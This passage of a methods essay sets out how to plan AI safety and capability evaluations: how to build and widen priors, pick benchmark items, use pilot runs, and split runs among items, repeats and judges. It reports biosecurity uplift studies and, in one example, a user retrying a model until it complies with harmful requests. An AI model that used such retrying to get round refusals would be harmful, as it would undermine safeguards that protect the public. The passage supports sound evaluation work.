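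The ranking of the groups is uncertain too. Parry and colleagues found no differences between them that were significant at the 5% level, though the order held in more than 75% of the samples they simulated from their data. In an earlier tournament, superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 participants on 38 questions answered in 2022 and resolved by mid-2025. Evaluators have little reason to exclude either group, and may want to ask both about the baseline, where their wet-lab forecasts differed most.

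Hong and colleagues did not use their planning assumptions in the analysis. Their pooled model used *weakly informative* priors, which only keep estimates within a reasonable range. They estimated that language models make success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Readers who think the planning assumptions were too optimistic can still accept that estimate.

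The choice of outcome also mattered. Success at cell culture was 68.8% with language models and 55.3% without, an effect of 0.58 in log-odds. The group with language models had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A yes/no outcome with a 55% rate gives about four times as much information per person about the log-odds as one with a 6.6% rate. So an evaluator who doubts the forecast baseline can protect the study by also recording steps that many participants will complete.

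### The same generation of models on a computer

A second study of novices used models of the same generation and found a large effect. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, had participants solve biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between using language models and using the internet alone. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer task each in one of the two conditions. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which were also available in the wet-lab study.

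Zhang and colleagues report that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but these figures are odds ratios. Accuracy rose roughly three-and-a-half-fold, from about 5% to a little over 17%. In log-odds, the effect is 1.43, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.93.

The table compares some of the individual results with those from the wet lab. The log-odds for the computer tasks are approximate because they use average scores as if they were success rates.

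| Task | Internet only | With language models | Effect in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet lab, all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −0.25 |
| Wet lab, cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.58 |
| Computer, long virology problem | 58.2% | 53.4% | −0.20 |
| Computer, questions about human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 1.80 |
| Computer, questions on virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% | 1.96 |
| Computer, one of the programming tasks | 16.7% | 77.8% | 2.86 |

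Part of the gap between the studies probably arises because answering a question is different from carrying out a procedure. Participants in the wet lab, with or without language models, rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn manual skills such as keeping cells sterile more easily from a demonstration than from text. The models also often gave wrong sequences when participants asked which DNA fragments and reagents to use, so the group with language models asked for the right materials no more often than the other group, though it submitted its first requests sooner.

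The effect can also disappear on computer-based tasks, as it did on the long virology problem. Participants in both conditions received the published paper on which the problem was based. Zhang and colleagues think the models had less to add because participants were reading a paper rather than searching the literature. They also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions, which makes the result harder to interpret. The troubleshooting questions came without a paper or similar help. A planner who borrows an effect from an earlier study needs to check what materials its participants were given.

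Suppose an evaluator had planned the wet-lab trial with a prior taken from the computer-based study, a normal curve centred on 1.43 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The wet-lab estimate of −0.25 is nearly seven of the prior's standard deviations below its centre. Even after allowing for the wet-lab trial's own error, the two results are 2.3 standard errors apart. The computer-based study's interval accounts for the limited number of people and questions, but not for how much the effect changes from one kind of task to another, which was the larger source of uncertainty.

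The six effects in the table have a standard deviation of about 1.3. This overstates how much the effect varies between tasks, because some of the spread is sampling error and the table includes Zhang and colleagues' largest and smallest effects. It still suggests that an evaluator moving to a new type of task should use a prior standard deviation closer to 1 than to 0.25. The evaluator should also choose the prior's centre carefully, because developers have released much stronger models since mid-2025.

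### Forecasts that were too low

Experts overestimated the effects of treatments in these trials, whereas forecasters have underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey in which experts and superforecasters expected language models to take until 2030 to reach certain capabilities related to biological risk. Models reached some of them within months. For example, OpenAI's o3 matched a group of top virologists on the troubleshooting questions that appear in the table.

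A single correction to the centre of the prior therefore can't work for every AI forecast. Halving every expected effect because social scientists overestimate theirs would make forecasts of benchmark scores worse. The factor b has to be estimated from forecasts of the same kind of quantity, and AI evaluators have few of those so far. The METR post recommends registering predictions before a trial, which would produce more such forecasts.

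After learning the wet-lab result, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. They expected a 2026 repeat of the trial to find a success rate of 7% with language models, and a 2030 repeat to find 11%. These numbers may be too low, judging by the record on benchmarks, or too high, judging by the record on field trials. A planner could reasonably keep the forecasters' central estimates and widen the range in both directions.

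### Widening a range that is too narrow

The forecasters in the second survey agreed closely. For the 2026 repeat, the middle half of their answers lay between 6% and 7.5%. Using that range as the width of a prior would be a mistake, because it measures how much the forecasters differ from one another, not how far they could all be from the truth. Even if the true rate were exactly 7%, about half of all repeats with 77 people would give a rate outside 5–9% because of chance in who takes part.

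Stated confidence is not a reliable guide to accuracy either. In the computer-based study, participants who said they were 100% sure of an answer scored about 45% with language models and about 35% without. They were novices answering difficult questions, so these figures can't be applied directly to experts. But together with DellaVigna and Vivalt's finding that confident forecasters do worse, the figures support checking a range against past results before relying on it.

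Suppose an analyst has a record of experts' 95% ranges for earlier questions and finds that the truth fell inside 60% of them. A normal curve has 60% of its probability within 0.84 standard deviations of the centre. The experts' limits, which they placed 1.96 of their own standard deviations away, therefore lie only 0.84 true standard deviations away. The true standard deviation is larger than the stated one by

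1.96 / 0.84 = 2.33.

If a share c of the 95% ranges contained the true value, the multiplier is 1.96/Φ⁻¹((1+c)/2), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

| Share of 95% ranges that contained the truth | Multiply the standard deviation by |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 1.2 |
| 80% | 1.5 |
| 60% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 2.9 |

The expert who put the weapons rate at 0.1–2.5% had a prior with a standard deviation of 0.83 in log-odds. Multiplying that by 2.33 gives 1.93, which widens the range to about 0.01–18%. If the analyst widens the priors for insults and phishing in the same way, the allocation for estimating the separate log-odds changes from about 270 runs for insults, 700 for phishing and 2,030 for weapons to about 150, 920 and 1,940. Phishing gains runs because its prior was already the widest of the three. The large-sample formula is unreliable with priors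 this wide, so the analyst should check the allocation by simulation.

The multiplier comes from assuming that the experts' errors follow a normal curve. If half of the ranges were as wide as they should be and the other half were about six times too narrow, about 60% would again contain the truth. Widening all of them by a factor of 2.33 would raise the share only to 77%, because the worst ranges would still be much too narrow, and it would make the good ones wider than they need to be.

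It also assumes that the experts are as likely to guess too high as too low. Ranges of the right width that sit 1.7 standard deviations too high also contain the truth 60% of the time, and the right correction is to move their centre. With enough past forecasts, an analyst can correct both the centre and the width by fitting a line to the results against the forecasts. The line gives the new centre, and the scatter of the results around it gives the width, after removing the part of the scatter that is error in the results themselves. If the scatter has a standard deviation of 0.8 and a typical result has a standard error of 0.4, the prior should have a standard deviation of √(0.8² − 0.4²) = 0.69.

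The track record used to widen experts' ranges has to be long enough and cover similar questions. If 6 of 10 ranges contained the truth, the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%, and the multiplier for widening the ranges anywhere from 1.4 to 4.9. With 60 of 100, the multiplier would be between 1.9 and 2.9. Ten seed questions are enough to show that experts are overconfident, but they give only a rough idea of how much to widen the ranges.

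Lastly, the analyst has to widen the expert's range for the effect itself, rather than the ranges for the two rates being compared. For the expert who gave one range for plain phishing requests and another for the same requests inside a story, widening both by a factor of 2.33 and subtracting them gives a story effect between −4.2 and 6.5 in log-odds, which is useless for planning. Widening the expert's direct estimate of the effect, 0.75 to 1.56, by the same factor gives 0.2 to 2.1. This range allows for considerable overconfidence and still reflects the expert's belief that stories raise the rate.

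## Priors from earlier models, pilot runs and language models

An evaluator without an expert panel, or without past forecasts to correct the panel's estimates, can build a prior from other sources. Earlier models may have attempted the same items, and a short pilot run of the new model gives a first estimate of its violation rates. A language model can also generate an estimate of almost any quantity.

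### Violation rates of earlier models

Suppose a developer's last five models complied with 12%, 8%, 6%, 4% and 3% of the phishing requests in a test, oldest first. In log-odds, these results have a mean of −2.77 and a standard deviation of 0.59. A planner who treats the next model's result as another draw from the same distribution would centre the prior on 5.9%. The prior's standard deviation in log-odds would be about 0.64, which is slightly larger because a mean estimated from only five results is uncertain.

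But the rate has fallen with every release, and a straight line fitted to the five log-odds predicts 2.0% for the next model. In the three-category evaluation, a planner allocating runs to estimate the separate log-odds would give phishing about 620 of the 3,000 runs if the rate is 5.9% and about 910 if it is 2.0%. Five results can't show whether the trend will continue, so the prior should be wide enough to make both rates plausible.

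### Using results on individual items

Averages leave out which items each earlier model failed. *BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, 2026), a paper largely from Google DeepMind, uses these item-level results to estimate a new model's benchmark score from a subset of the items. The method needs *reference models* that have already attempted every item. The paper tests it on capability benchmarks, but the method works the same way if the score is a violation rate.

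Take a test of 1,000 prompts and two reference models. Both produced a violation on 20 prompts, only the first did on 50, only the second did on 30, and neither did on 900. The method then goes through five steps:

1. Put all items with the same reference results into one group. The example has four groups.
2. Give the new model's rate in each group a normal prior, centred on the average of the reference results. The centres here are 100%, 50%, 50% and 0%, which makes 6% for the whole test. The covariance between two groups is α·exp(−β·d/K), where K is the number of reference models and d is the number whose results differ between the two groups. Groups with similar histories therefore have correlated rates.
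3. For each remaining item, calculate how much one run would reduce the variance of the overall score, and run the item with the largest expected information gain. With normal curves, the gain is half the logarithm of the variance before the run divided by the variance after it, and it doesn't depend on how the run turns out.
4. Update the estimates for all groups, and from time to time re-estimate α and β from the new model's results.
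5. Stop when two conditions hold. The estimated score must have moved by less than one threshold over a recent stretch of runs, and its 95% interval must be narrower than a second threshold. Cordero Encinar and colleagues set the first to 0.5 percentage points and tried values from 0.5 to 3 points for the second.

The correlations between groups reduce the number of runs needed, but they can also distort the estimates. Suppose α is 0.04, which gives each group's rate a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, β is 1, and a single result has a noise variance of 0.25. If the evaluator runs 10 of the 50 prompts on which only the first reference model failed and sees 8 violations, the estimate for that group rises from 50% to 68%. The estimate for the 900 prompts on which neither model failed also rises, from 0% to 11%, although the evaluator hasn't run any of them. Because that group is so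 large, the estimated rate for the whole test rises from 6% to 17.5%.

To avoid this, Cordero Encinar and colleagues draw items at random instead of choosing them when many items share the same reference results. Each group then gets runs roughly in proportion to its size. They also change the estimate to the plain average of the observed results, corrected for groups that the random draw over- or under-represented.

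Most safety tests would probably trigger this switch. If every reference model refuses most of the requests, hundreds of prompts have identical records. The old results would still make the estimate more precise, but they wouldn't help the evaluator decide which prompts to run. A finer score, such as a harmfulness grade, would separate more of the prompts.

### Inside and outside the range of the reference models

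Cordero Encinar and colleagues tested the method in two settings. In one, they drew ten new models at random from the same pool as the reference models. In the other, they treated the ten best models as new, removed the next 20%, and took the reference models from the rest. The table gives the average reduction in error from using half of the reference pool, compared with the mean of a random sample. The ranges cover the six benchmarks in each row, and the error combines all sample sizes, with more weight on large ones.

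| Scores | New models inside the reference range | New models above it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 30% (20–37%) | 21% (10–31%) |
| Continuous, such as the probability given to the right answer | 46% (32–63%) | 37% (29–50%) |

A random sample would need to be roughly 1.6 times as large to cut its error by 21%. Other methods that rely on reference models did much worse above the range. On the yes/no scores of MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge benchmark, ProEval's error was 2.4 times that of a random sample inside the range and about 16 times that of a random sample above it.

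*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) casts doubt on the value of choosing items. It compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with at most 50 items per new model. When new and old models came from the same pool, fitting a regression to a random sample of items cut the average error by 37% compared with the sample's plain mean. Choosing the best of 10,000 random samples increased the reduction only to 42%. When the new models were better than the old ones, none of the existing methods consistently beat the plain mean. A method the paper adapted from other statistical work did, but the gains were modest.

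The results of Cordero Encinar and colleagues partly support this view, although they present them as overturning it. On yes/no scores, BayesAME with randomly drawn items had 10–35% less error than the plain mean. The method fell back on random items in seven of the twelve yes/no tests, and in the other five, choosing the items cut the error by a further 5–13%. With continuous scores, choosing them cut it by up to 27%. Modelling how results on different items are correlated therefore accounts for most of the gain on yes/no data, as Zhang, Dorner and Hardt argued. Choosing items adds to that gain when the old results distinguish the items from one another. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, also got better results on yes/no data than any rival method by choosing informative items that don't duplicate one another.

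The gains above the range may not extend to a new generation of models, because the gap that Cordero Encinar and colleagues created spanned only a fifth of a ranking of existing models. The gains were also smaller when they used a smaller share of their pools as reference models. The pools held between 44 and 448 models, and few safety tests have past results for that many.

Like the method of Kher and colleagues, BayesAME uses the same distribution to choose items and to calculate the reported score, so any doubt about the prior also applies to that score. Its interval shrinks to zero width once the model has attempted every item, so the interval describes accuracy on the benchmark, not performance on other requests.

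### A small model as a surrogate

An evaluator with no past results can generate some by running a smaller model, called a *surrogate*, on every item before the real evaluation. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* uses a surrogate to divide a limited number of expert labels among questions.

The surrogate answers each question ten times, and a program groups answers with the same meaning. The *semantic entropy* of a question is the entropy of the groups' shares of the ten answers. If seven answers mean one thing, two another and one a third, the entropy is 1.16 bits, and if all ten agree, it is 0. Questions with zero entropy form one stratum, and the rest are sorted by entropy and split into four strata of equal size.

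Neyman allocation needs the standard deviation of the target model's errors in each stratum, which nobody knows yet. The method substitutes a guess based on how far the surrogate agrees with itself. If p_h is the average share of the most common answer in stratum h, and N_h is the number of questions in it, the stratum gets labels in proportion to

N_h · (√(p_h(1−p_h)) + 0.75).

The square root can't exceed 0.5, so a question in the most uncertain stratum is at most 1.25/0.75 = 1.67 times as likely to get a label as one in the most certain stratum. The squared error was 83.7% of that from uniform sampling with a constant of 0.75, and 87.6% with a constant of 5, which makes the allocation nearly proportional to stratum size. Strictly proportional allocation gave 91.4%, so grouping the questions into strata accounted for about half of the improvement seen with 0.75.

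Across four benchmarks, the method's squared error was up to 28% lower than that of uniform sampling. It needed 15–28% fewer labels to reach the same precision, with an average saving of 22.9%. On one benchmark with 3,000 questions, it matched the precision of 200 uniformly sampled labels with 144, but it also needed 30,000 answers from the surrogate. The method is a good choice if experts write the labels and the surrogate is cheap, but it is less attractive if the runs are the main cost and the surrogate costs nearly as much as the target.

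The final estimate weights each stratum by its size, so it is unbiased even if the surrogate is a bad guide, provided every stratum gets at least one label. The surrogate supplies only a design prior, which is most likely to be poor when the items that are difficult for the small model differ from those that are difficult for the model being evaluated. In a safety test, a surrogate that refuses everything would put all prompts in the zero-entropy stratum and give no guidance. The experiments used questions whose answers a program can compare, so semantic entropy was much easier to calculate than it would be for a long reply to a harmful request.

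### What a pilot can estimate

A pilot is a small first round of runs on the new model itself, so it avoids the question of whether an older or smaller model is similar enough. Choice researchers routinely use pilots. *Evaluating Electric Micro-Mobility Related Mode Choice Stated Preferences* (2025) describes a typical case, in which researchers gave 145 people a first questionnaire built with uninformative priors, then used the estimated coefficients as priors for the main design. The same approach suits language models that evaluators can only query. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) repeatedly asks models to choose between options. In a study like this, pilot estimates of the choice probabilities can guide which questions to ask and how often to repeat them.

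A pilot is good at measuring things that happen often, such as the cost of a run or the rate at which the grader fails, but poor at measuring rare violations. Suppose the evaluator spends 150 runs on a pilot, 50 in each category, and the true violation rates are 30%, 5% and 0.5%. The estimate for insults, the most common violation, will be within about 13 points of the true rate 95% of the time. For weapons, the rarest, there is a 78% chance of seeing no violations, which is compatible with any rate up to about 6%.

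The pilot can still improve the allocation. If it finds 15 violations for insults, 2 for phishing and none for weapons, and the planner adds half a violation and half a non-violation to each count, the estimated rates are 30%, 4.9% and 1.0%. Allocating 3,000 runs to minimize the summed variance of the three separate log-odds, based on these estimates, gives 385 runs to insults, 820 to phishing and 1,795 to weapons. The summed variance is then 2.5% above the minimum, compared with 55% for equal shares. About one pilot in five finds a single weapons violation, which raises the estimated weapons rate to 2.9% and leaves the variance 18% above the minimum.

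These results are good because the three rates are far apart. When the rates are close, the planner's allocation mostly reflects noise. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) studies the Neyman rule for comparing two groups when the planner estimates both standard deviations from a pilot. It keeps the pilot small as the main experiment grows, so the pilot's errors never average out. For normally distributed outcomes and a pilot of 20, an equal split is better whenever the ratio of the two true standard deviations is between 0.70 and 1.43. With a pilot of 50, the range is 0.81 to 1.23.

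For rates of 30% and 50%, the ratio of the standard deviations is 0.92, which is inside both ranges, but allocating runs from a pilot of ten per category would make the variance of the estimated difference only about 0.6% higher than with equal shares. For rates of 5% and 30%, the ratio is 0.48, and the same pilot would reduce the variance by about 2.5%, compared with 11% if the planner knew the rates. In 60% of such pilots, the rarer behaviour doesn't occur and the planner has to fall back on equal shares.

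Cai and Rafi also found that pilots help less when rare, extreme outcomes account for much of the variance, as they do when violations are rare. In the ten completed experiments they examined from the American Economic Association's registry, the groups often had such similar variances that a small pilot would probably not have helped. In their simulations, shrinking the allocation towards equal shares was the best remedy.

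### Language models as forecasters

Asking a language model for a prior takes seconds. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested priors from six frontier models and found them about as informative as five samples from the real data. Combining these priors with real data tended to give more accurate estimates than starting from a naive prior. Five extra samples would help an agent evaluation with ten runs per category but make almost no difference to one with a thousand.

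The models are also overconfident. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic et al., 2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about personality, health and jobs, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time. Larger models did better, with coverage of 43% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy or coverage, and in a small extra experiment web search made the estimates worse overall.

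On one set of health questions, the models mostly guessed too low. Their median answer was 18%, while the true median was 40%. An evaluator who relied on such forecasts for common violations would underestimate how often they occur.

Hobor and colleagues repaired the coverage with *conformal prediction*, which uses questions with known answers. For each of these, the analyst divides the error of the model's estimate by the width of its interval, then finds the value q that 95% of the ratios stay below. The new interval for any other question is

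estimate ± q × (width of the model's interval).

This brought coverage close to 95% in most cases, with q usually between 2 and 5. Hobor and colleagues describe this as widening the intervals two to five times, but their formula widens them four to ten times, because the new interval extends q times the original width on each side of the estimate. That range is also closer to the correction for a normal curve, where reaching 95% coverage takes intervals 3.4 times as wide if the original coverage is 44%, and 7.7 times as wide if it is 20%.

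Widening the interval this much can leave little of the prior information. Suppose a model puts the weapons rate at 0.5%, with an interval from 0.2% to 1.5%. If q were 3 in log-odds, the corrected interval would run from about 0.001% to 69%. The method also needs known answers to questions of the same kind. Hobor and colleagues call for at least 15 per model and topic, but an exact 95% guarantee requires at least 19. Evaluators should use results published after the model's training data ends, since the model may remember older ones.

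*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposed using a panel of simulated experts to judge how likely each doubt about a safety case is to be justified. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Barrett and colleagues assigned expert roles, such as economist and policy analyst, to 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini and put them through the repeated rounds of the Delphi method. The process ended when the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds.

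On 100 forecasting questions about events after the model's training cutoff, Barrett and colleagues found the panel better calibrated than the human forecasters on the website Metaculus, even though the humans had more recent information. The panel then judged eight doubts about a safety case on cyber misuse. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, and when Barrett and colleagues repeated the process ten times, each estimate had a standard deviation of 4 to 7 points. An evaluator could hardly use these numbers to decide which of the seven to test first.

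Barrett and colleagues value the method partly because others can reproduce it, but 50 copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. The final average also gives more weight to copies whose answers changed least between rounds, whether or not those answers are right.

### Which source to use when

A planner's choice of source for the prior depends on what is new about the evaluation. The table compares the sources for cases where the model, the items or the behaviour under test has no direct precedent.

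| Source | New model, familiar items | New item set, familiar behaviour | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier models | Best source if the new model resembles them | Category rates may carry over, item results don't | No records |
| Pilot runs | Useful, but imprecise for rare violations | Useful, and shows faulty items | The only direct evidence, if violations are common enough to appear |
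| Language models | Cheap, and past results allow recalibration | Recalibration may no longer fit | No similar known answers to recalibrate with |
| Human experts | Can allow for changes in training that old results miss | Can judge whether the items are harder | Can reason from related behaviours, with wide ranges |

Missing records limit the first row more than the table shows, because developers rarely run every old model on every item. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) covers tasks that few models have attempted, where those models answered different questions. It predicts a model's score on a task the model hasn't attempted, using that model's answers to other tasks and other models' answers to this one. If the task tests a new behaviour, no model's answers to it are available.

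Planners can also combine sources. Suppose a pilot of 50 runs finds no weapons violations. The expert put the weapons rate at 0.1–2.5%, and the planner widened that range to a standard deviation of 1.27 in log-odds. Updating this prior with the pilot result moves its centre from 0.5% to about 0.3% and lowers the standard deviation to about 1.08. If the priors for insults and phishing stay the same, weapons gets about 2,250 of the 3,000 runs instead of 2,170. If the pilot had found five violations, the planner would have good reason to doubt the expert's range.

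## Dividing runs among items, repeats and models

The allocations among insults, phishing and weapons assumed that every item in a category has the same violation rate. Under that assumption, an evaluator learns as much from 20 runs of one phishing request as from one run of each of 20 requests. Real requests have different violation rates, so after setting the number of runs for a category, the evaluator still has to choose between testing more items and repeating the same ones. With several models to test, the evaluator also has to decide how many runs each model gets.

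### The variance of a mean score

Suppose a model attempts N items K times each, and the evaluator reports the share of all N·K runs that were violations. Write p_i for the model's violation rate on item i and μ for the average of these rates over all the items the evaluator might have drawn. The reported share depends on two variances:

- the *between-item variance* σ_b², which is the variance of p_i across items
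- the *within-item variance* σ_w², which is the average of p_i(1−p_i), the variance of one run on a given item

The average of K runs on item i differs from p_i by chance, with variance p_i(1−p_i)/K, and p_i itself differs from μ. Averaging over N independently drawn items divides both by N:

Var = σ_b²/N + σ_w²/(N·K).

Repeats shrink only the second term.

For a yes/no outcome, the within-item variance σ_w² and the between-item variance σ_b² add up to μ(1−μ), because σ_w² is μ minus the average of p_i², and σ_b² is the average of p_i² minus μ². An evaluator with a prior for the overall rate μ therefore needs only one more number to estimate both variances, the share of the total variance that is between items.

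The total variance can be split in any proportion between variance across items and variance within them. Suppose the overall success rate for weapons requests is 0.5%. If every request succeeds at that rate, the between-item variance is zero and a repeat is as informative as a new item. If one request in 200 always succeeds and the others never do, the within-item variance is zero and repeats add no information. The total variance is about 0.005 in both cases, and with one run per item the results would look the same.

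### The best number of repeats

If an item costs c_item to write and check, and a run costs c_run to carry out and grade, a budget B pays for N = B/(c_item + c_run·K) items. Substituting this into the variance and multiplying out gives

B·Var = σ_b²·c_item + σ_w²·c_run + σ_b²·c_run·K + σ_w²·c_item/K.

Only the last two terms depend on K. One rises with K and the other falls, and their sum is smallest where they are equal, at

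K* = √( (c_item/c_run) × (σ_w²/σ_b²) ).

Repeats are worth buying when new items are expensive or when the model's behaviour on a single item varies a lot.

Suppose σ_b² is 0.04 and σ_w² is 0.12, an item costs $40, a run costs $5, and the budget is $13,000. These variances correspond to an average violation rate of 20%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between items. The formula gives K* = √(8 × 3) = 4.9, so the evaluator should run each item five times, and the budget then covers 200 items.

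| Runs per item | Items | Total runs | Standard error | Variance above the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288 | 288 | 0.024 | 74% |
| 2 | 260 | 520 | 0.020 | 20% |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 0.018 | – |
| 10 | 144 | 1,440 | 0.019 | 13% |
| 20 | 92 | 1,840 | 0.022 | 56% |

The variance changes slowly near K*, the best number of repeats. If the evaluator uses r times K* repeats, the variance rises by a factor of at most (2 + r + 1/r)/4, ignoring rounding. Using half or twice K* therefore raises the variance by at most 12.5%. Because K* is proportional to the square root of the variance ratio, misjudging that ratio by a factor of four also raises the variance by at most 12.5%.

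### A prior for the variance ratio

The Bayesian design depends on the prior only through the means of σ_b² and σ_w², because the variance of the score for any given K is a weighted sum of the two. Suppose the evaluator thinks σ_b² is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.08, and σ_b² + σ_w² is 0.16 in both cases. The means are then 0.05 and 0.11, and the best K is √(8 × 2.2) = 4.2. Averaging the ratios σ_w²/σ_b², which are 7 and 1, would give 5.7, which is too high to minimize the variance averaged over the prior.

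A small pilot can estimate σ_w², the average within-item variance. Two runs of item i disagree with probability 2p_i(1−p_i), so the expected share of items on which a pair of runs disagrees is 2σ_w², or 24% in the example. Running 50 items twice each estimates σ_w² with a standard error of about 0.03. An error of that size in either direction would lead an evaluator who already knows the overall rate to use 3 or 11 repeats instead of 5, raising the variance by 6% or 16% respectively. The pilot costs $2,500, but its runs can count towards the final result if the items and settings don't change.

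An evaluator without a pilot can estimate the split between σ_b² and σ_w² from published benchmarks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) analysed millions of question-level results and found that a model's success rates on different questions roughly follow a Beta(p, 1−p) distribution, where p is the model's average accuracy. Under this distribution, the model gets most questions nearly always right or nearly always wrong, and σ_b² and σ_w² both equal p(1−p)/2. The best K is then √(c_item/c_run), or about 3 at the prices above. If σ_b² were actually 0.04 and σ_w² were 0.12, using 3 repeats instead of 5 would raise the variance of the estimate by 6%.

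All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, and he leaves open whether the findings hold for other evaluations. Violations may well be distributed differently, since a model's safety training affects some kinds of request more than others.

A safety evaluator may also want to estimate something other than the mean. In an example adapted from Wang, one model complies with every harmful request 10% of the time, and another always complies with half of the requests and never with the rest. The average violation rates are 10% and 50%, so the first model looks much safer. But a user who can retry indefinitely will eventually get an answer to every request from the first model and to only half from the second. An evaluator worried about such users needs enough repeats to find out which items have a rate of exactly zero, and the formula for K* doesn't apply there.

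### Measured sources of variance

Studies that measure these components disagree about whether repeats are worth the money, mostly because they estimate different quantities. Repeats do little for a single model's score on multiple-choice questions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, extends the variance formula to the wording of the prompt and the choice of *judge*, a language model that grades answers. Leaving out the interactions between these factors, the formula becomes

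Var = σ_item²/N + σ_prompt²/V + σ_judge²/M + σ_run²/(N·V·M·R),

for N items, V prompt wordings, M judges and R repeats. The repeats appear only in the last term, which the other three numbers have already made small.

Messing tested this on 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test that needs no judge. Differences between items accounted for about 80% of the variance of the score, and the wording of the prompt for 2.7%. Messing first estimated the components from a pilot with 30 items and then chose each addition by its predicted effect. The resulting plan added items until the pool ran out and then added prompt wordings. A plan that ran every item three times had 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error at the same budget. This is roughly the increase expected if repeats add almost no information, because using a third as many items makes the error √3 ≈ 1.7 times as large.

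A third plan used one wording and one run per item, and its error stopped falling once it had used all 200 items. Averaging over wordings cut that error roughly in half at the larger budgets. But the small prompt-related share depends on every wording working properly. Messing excluded a fifth wording that didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, which cut many answers short. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share to 70%. A pilot can find such a fault with few runs.

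Wang reached nearly the opposite conclusion about repeats because he measured the *difference* between two models on the same questions. The same questions tend to be hard for models of similar ability, so much of the variation between items cancels out, but the randomness in each model's answers does not. On the MATH500 mathematics problems, with about 1,000 answers per question, the standard error from the models' random answers was about twice the standard error from the choice of questions. On the software problems of SWE-bench Verified, the ratio was about six when the two models were training runs started from the same checkpoint.

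In that training experiment, averaging the results of five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference between the two runs from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors, close to the 2.1-fold improvement that the variance formula predicts. Wang calculates that 36 answers per question would make it possible to detect effects about a quarter as large as those detectable with one answer. That may be prohibitively expensive, since 36 passes over all 500 problems would cost about $59,000 per model at the median cost that Ndzomga found for agents.

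The split also depends on temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, randomness in the models' answers contributed more noise than the choice of questions at a temperature of 0.8 and less at 0.2, though the total noise hardly changed. A prior for the variance ratio therefore has to come from runs at the evaluation's temperature.

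### Judges and raters

Identifying harmful answers usually requires a judge, and in a safety test the judge can matter more than the items. Messing examined 141 answers from four models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark published by MLCommons, which funded the study. Three judges rated each answer. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average rating. Their disagreements about particular answers or under particular prompt wordings brought the judges' share to 73%. Variation between repeated ratings contributed less than 0.5%.

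That last figure is for repeated ratings of the same answer. Messing treated each answer as a separate item, so the study provides little evidence about how much a safety evaluator would gain from having the tested model answer each request more than once.

Using three judges and three wordings lowered the projected standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of one judge and one wording. A full design with five wordings and eight repeats cost 120 times as much as one judge and one wording, and lowered the standard error only a further 5%.

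Evaluators can get much of the benefit of several judges without collecting more ratings. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) assigns judges in rotation, so that each rates an equal share of the answers. If each judge's bias is a fixed amount, the biases then cancel in the average. The paper reports variances on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that judges score from 1 to 10. For one small model, the variance was 1.53 between conversations, 0.27 between repeated answers, 0.95 between judges, and 1.49 for everything else.

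With one answer per conversation and the same judge throughout, the variance of the average score is

(1.53 + 0.27 + 1.49)/80 + 0.95 = 0.99,

which is a standard error of about one point on the ten-point scale. If five judges each rate 16 of the conversations, the last term vanishes and the standard error falls to 0.20. The number of ratings is 80 in both cases. Judges who share a bias will still all be wrong together, because the method only brings the score to the average of the five.

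These measurements also give a rough value for the variance ratio. If within-item variance is the variance between answers plus the unexplained remainder, it is 1.0 to 1.6 times the between-item variance for the three models that Zhu and colleagues tested. Wang's curve implies a ratio of 1 for a very different kind of test. With these ratios and a cost ratio of 8, the best K is between 2.8 and 3.5.

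Zhu and colleagues recommend collecting one answer per conversation and repeating conversations only after the pool runs out. This is the special case of the formula in which a new item costs nothing beyond its runs. It suits an evaluator with thousands of prompts on file better than one who pays specialists to write each new task.

Evaluators who use human raters must also choose between more items and more ratings per item, and the best split depends on how they use the ratings. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated comparisons between two models, using statistical distributions fitted to five sets of human ratings, including ratings of toxic comments and chatbot safety. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough to detect the difference between the models on at least one measure, usually with more than ten ratings per item.

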